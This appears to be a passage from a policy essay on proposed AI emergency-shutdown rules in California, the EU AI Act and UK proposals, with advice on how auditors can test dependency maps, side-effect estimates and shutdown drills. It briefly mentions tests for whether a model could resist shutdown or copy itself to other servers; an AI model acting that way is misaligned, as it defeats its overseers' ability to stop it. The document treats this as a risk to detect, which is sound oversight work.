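Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would require developers to prepare verified plans for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself.

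The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would work out these plans with their cloud providers, and that independent experts would test them periodically. The tests would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Involving cloud providers is useful because they control several of the places where a shutdown can fail. They also know which other customers share the machines, so the same tests could cover side effects with little extra work.

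The recommendations would also limit the state's power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure sufficient to eliminate the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

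The least restrictive measure isn't always the least harmful. Blocking one kind of request restricts a model less than slowing it down for everyone, but it could hurt more people if the blocked requests are checks on drug doses. Under a strict reading of "eliminate", neither a rollback nor a suspension would be enough in the example of the bank attacks, because they prevent 70% and 95% of the harm. Officials would then have to do something more drastic, though they would probably read the rule more loosely. Compelling evidence should also put the probability of the danger well above 27.6%, the point at which suspension beats a rollback.

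The investigation after each order is the most promising part for studying side effects. If the emergency office used it to ask customers what they had lost, planners would have measurements to use for the next order.

None of this is binding. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Legislators still have time to add a duty to test for side effects.

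### The European Union

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

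Article 14 doesn't use the term "side effects", but it requires some thought about them because a provider can't design for a safe state without knowing what the system controls.

Article 9 of the same Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test high-risk systems. An abrupt stop in the middle of a task is a foreseeable risk, so the two articles together can reasonably be read as requiring a test of the stop. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had reason to rule on that reading. The EU's rules for trading firms explicitly require a test of the kill function every year.

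Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the Act. If a company builds a high-risk product on someone else's general-purpose model, the company has to make the product stop safely. Its auditor should therefore ask what happens when the company presses its own stop button and when the model's provider stops the model without warning.

Providers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with their obligations under the Act. Signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable. They also report serious incidents involving their models, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This reporting duty may not cover disruption caused by withdrawing a model, because a deliberate withdrawal isn't obviously an incident or a malfunction.

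Companies' own safety frameworks can go further than the law. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to prepare and run exercises for incidents that might require it to restrict access to a model. Such exercises will reveal little about side effects unless customers take part. Companies revise these frameworks often, so an auditor should ask for the current text and for records showing that the exercises took place.

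### The United Kingdom

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. He also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres during a threat to national security, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government has not adopted the amendment. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May 2026 confirmed Parliament would carry the bill over to the next session.

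Clement-Jones said the powers would stop a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure. But Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, so using the powers would mean switching off part of what they are meant to protect. This makes it especially important that the powers come with a duty to find out what else runs in a data centre before it is switched off.

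In interim advice of August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations that use AI agents to keep the ability to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, it also asks them to identify possible failure scenarios. Payments left half-finished by a shutdown would be an obvious scenario to include, but an organisation could follow the advice while listing only the ways an agent might misbehave.

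Joint guidance by the British centre and its American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts is a little broader. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assess how the risks of AI agents might affect their operations. It also recommends considering other ways of doing repetitive tasks, or dropping tasks of little value, which would leave less to disrupt. All of this is advice, so ignoring it breaks no law.

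### Checking the evidence

California plans to license independent organisations to check AI companies' safety work, but it won't be able to start soon because the executive order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria. The auditors' independence is another problem. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The expert panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

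Even a claim that a measure stops the system needs careful checking. A-Team Insight, which covers technology in financial markets, notes that features meant to keep a service available, such as sending its traffic to another cloud region, can undo a shutdown. Testing only whether one address stops responding therefore doesn't establish that the whole system has stopped.

To check a dependency map, the auditor can draw customers at random from the billing records, which the team that made the map doesn't control, and see whether the map lists each one with a correct fallback. If the entries for 10% of customers are missing or wrong, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time, since

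$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96.$$

If only 1% are missing or wrong, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore check every hospital and every customer with agents that make payments, and use the random sample for the rest. Billing records don't include indirect users, so the auditor also has to ask the sampled customers who relies on them.

The estimate is harder to check because nobody can observe a full suspension before it happens. But most providers have accidental outages, and they can predict the loss from an outage of a given length before measuring the actual loss. Suppose a provider gives ranges that it expects to contain the actual loss 90% of the time, but the losses from three of five outages fall outside them. If the ranges were that reliable and the errors were independent, three or more misses in five would happen less than 1% of the time. The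 auditor should then ask for wider ranges or better data behind them.

A drill record with no failures deserves suspicion too. If a demanding drill has a 30% chance of finding a fault, twelve such drills would all find nothing only about 1.4% of the time. The company may have an exceptionally good system, but it is more likely that its drills were too easy or nobody wrote the failures down. An auditor who marks companies down for every failure will encourage easy drills and unrecorded failures. It is fairer to judge companies by how quickly they repaired the faults and whether they then repeated the drill.

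An auditor can get better evidence about the named decision-maker by telephoning on a Sunday night than by reading an organisation chart. The auditor can ask whoever answers what they are allowed to stop without approval, and what they would want to know about the side effects before stopping it.

The full list is short enough to use in one meeting:

| Ask for | It should contain | A hollow answer |
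|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Customers, agents and fallbacks, with a date for every entry | A diagram of the company's own servers, or a map older than the current model |
| Estimate of side effects | Low and high figures, a source for each input, and deaths and injuries listed separately | A single total, or "we expect minimal disruption" |
| Drill records | Dates, how busy the system was, every failure, and who repaired it | "All drills passed", with proof that the model stopped but nothing about its users |
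| Untested parts | Each part, why nobody has tested it, and the pessimistic figure used instead | "None", which can't be true if any hospital relies on the system |
| Restart plan | The checks to pass, the order in which users return, and how long each stage takes | "We will restore service as soon as it is safe" |
| Named decision-maker | One person and a deputy, with written authority and working telephone numbers | "Senior management", or a committee that has to meet first |
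| Changes that void the results | Specific events, such as a new model, new tools for agents or a customer closing its fallback, and the person who watches for them | "We review the plan once a year" |
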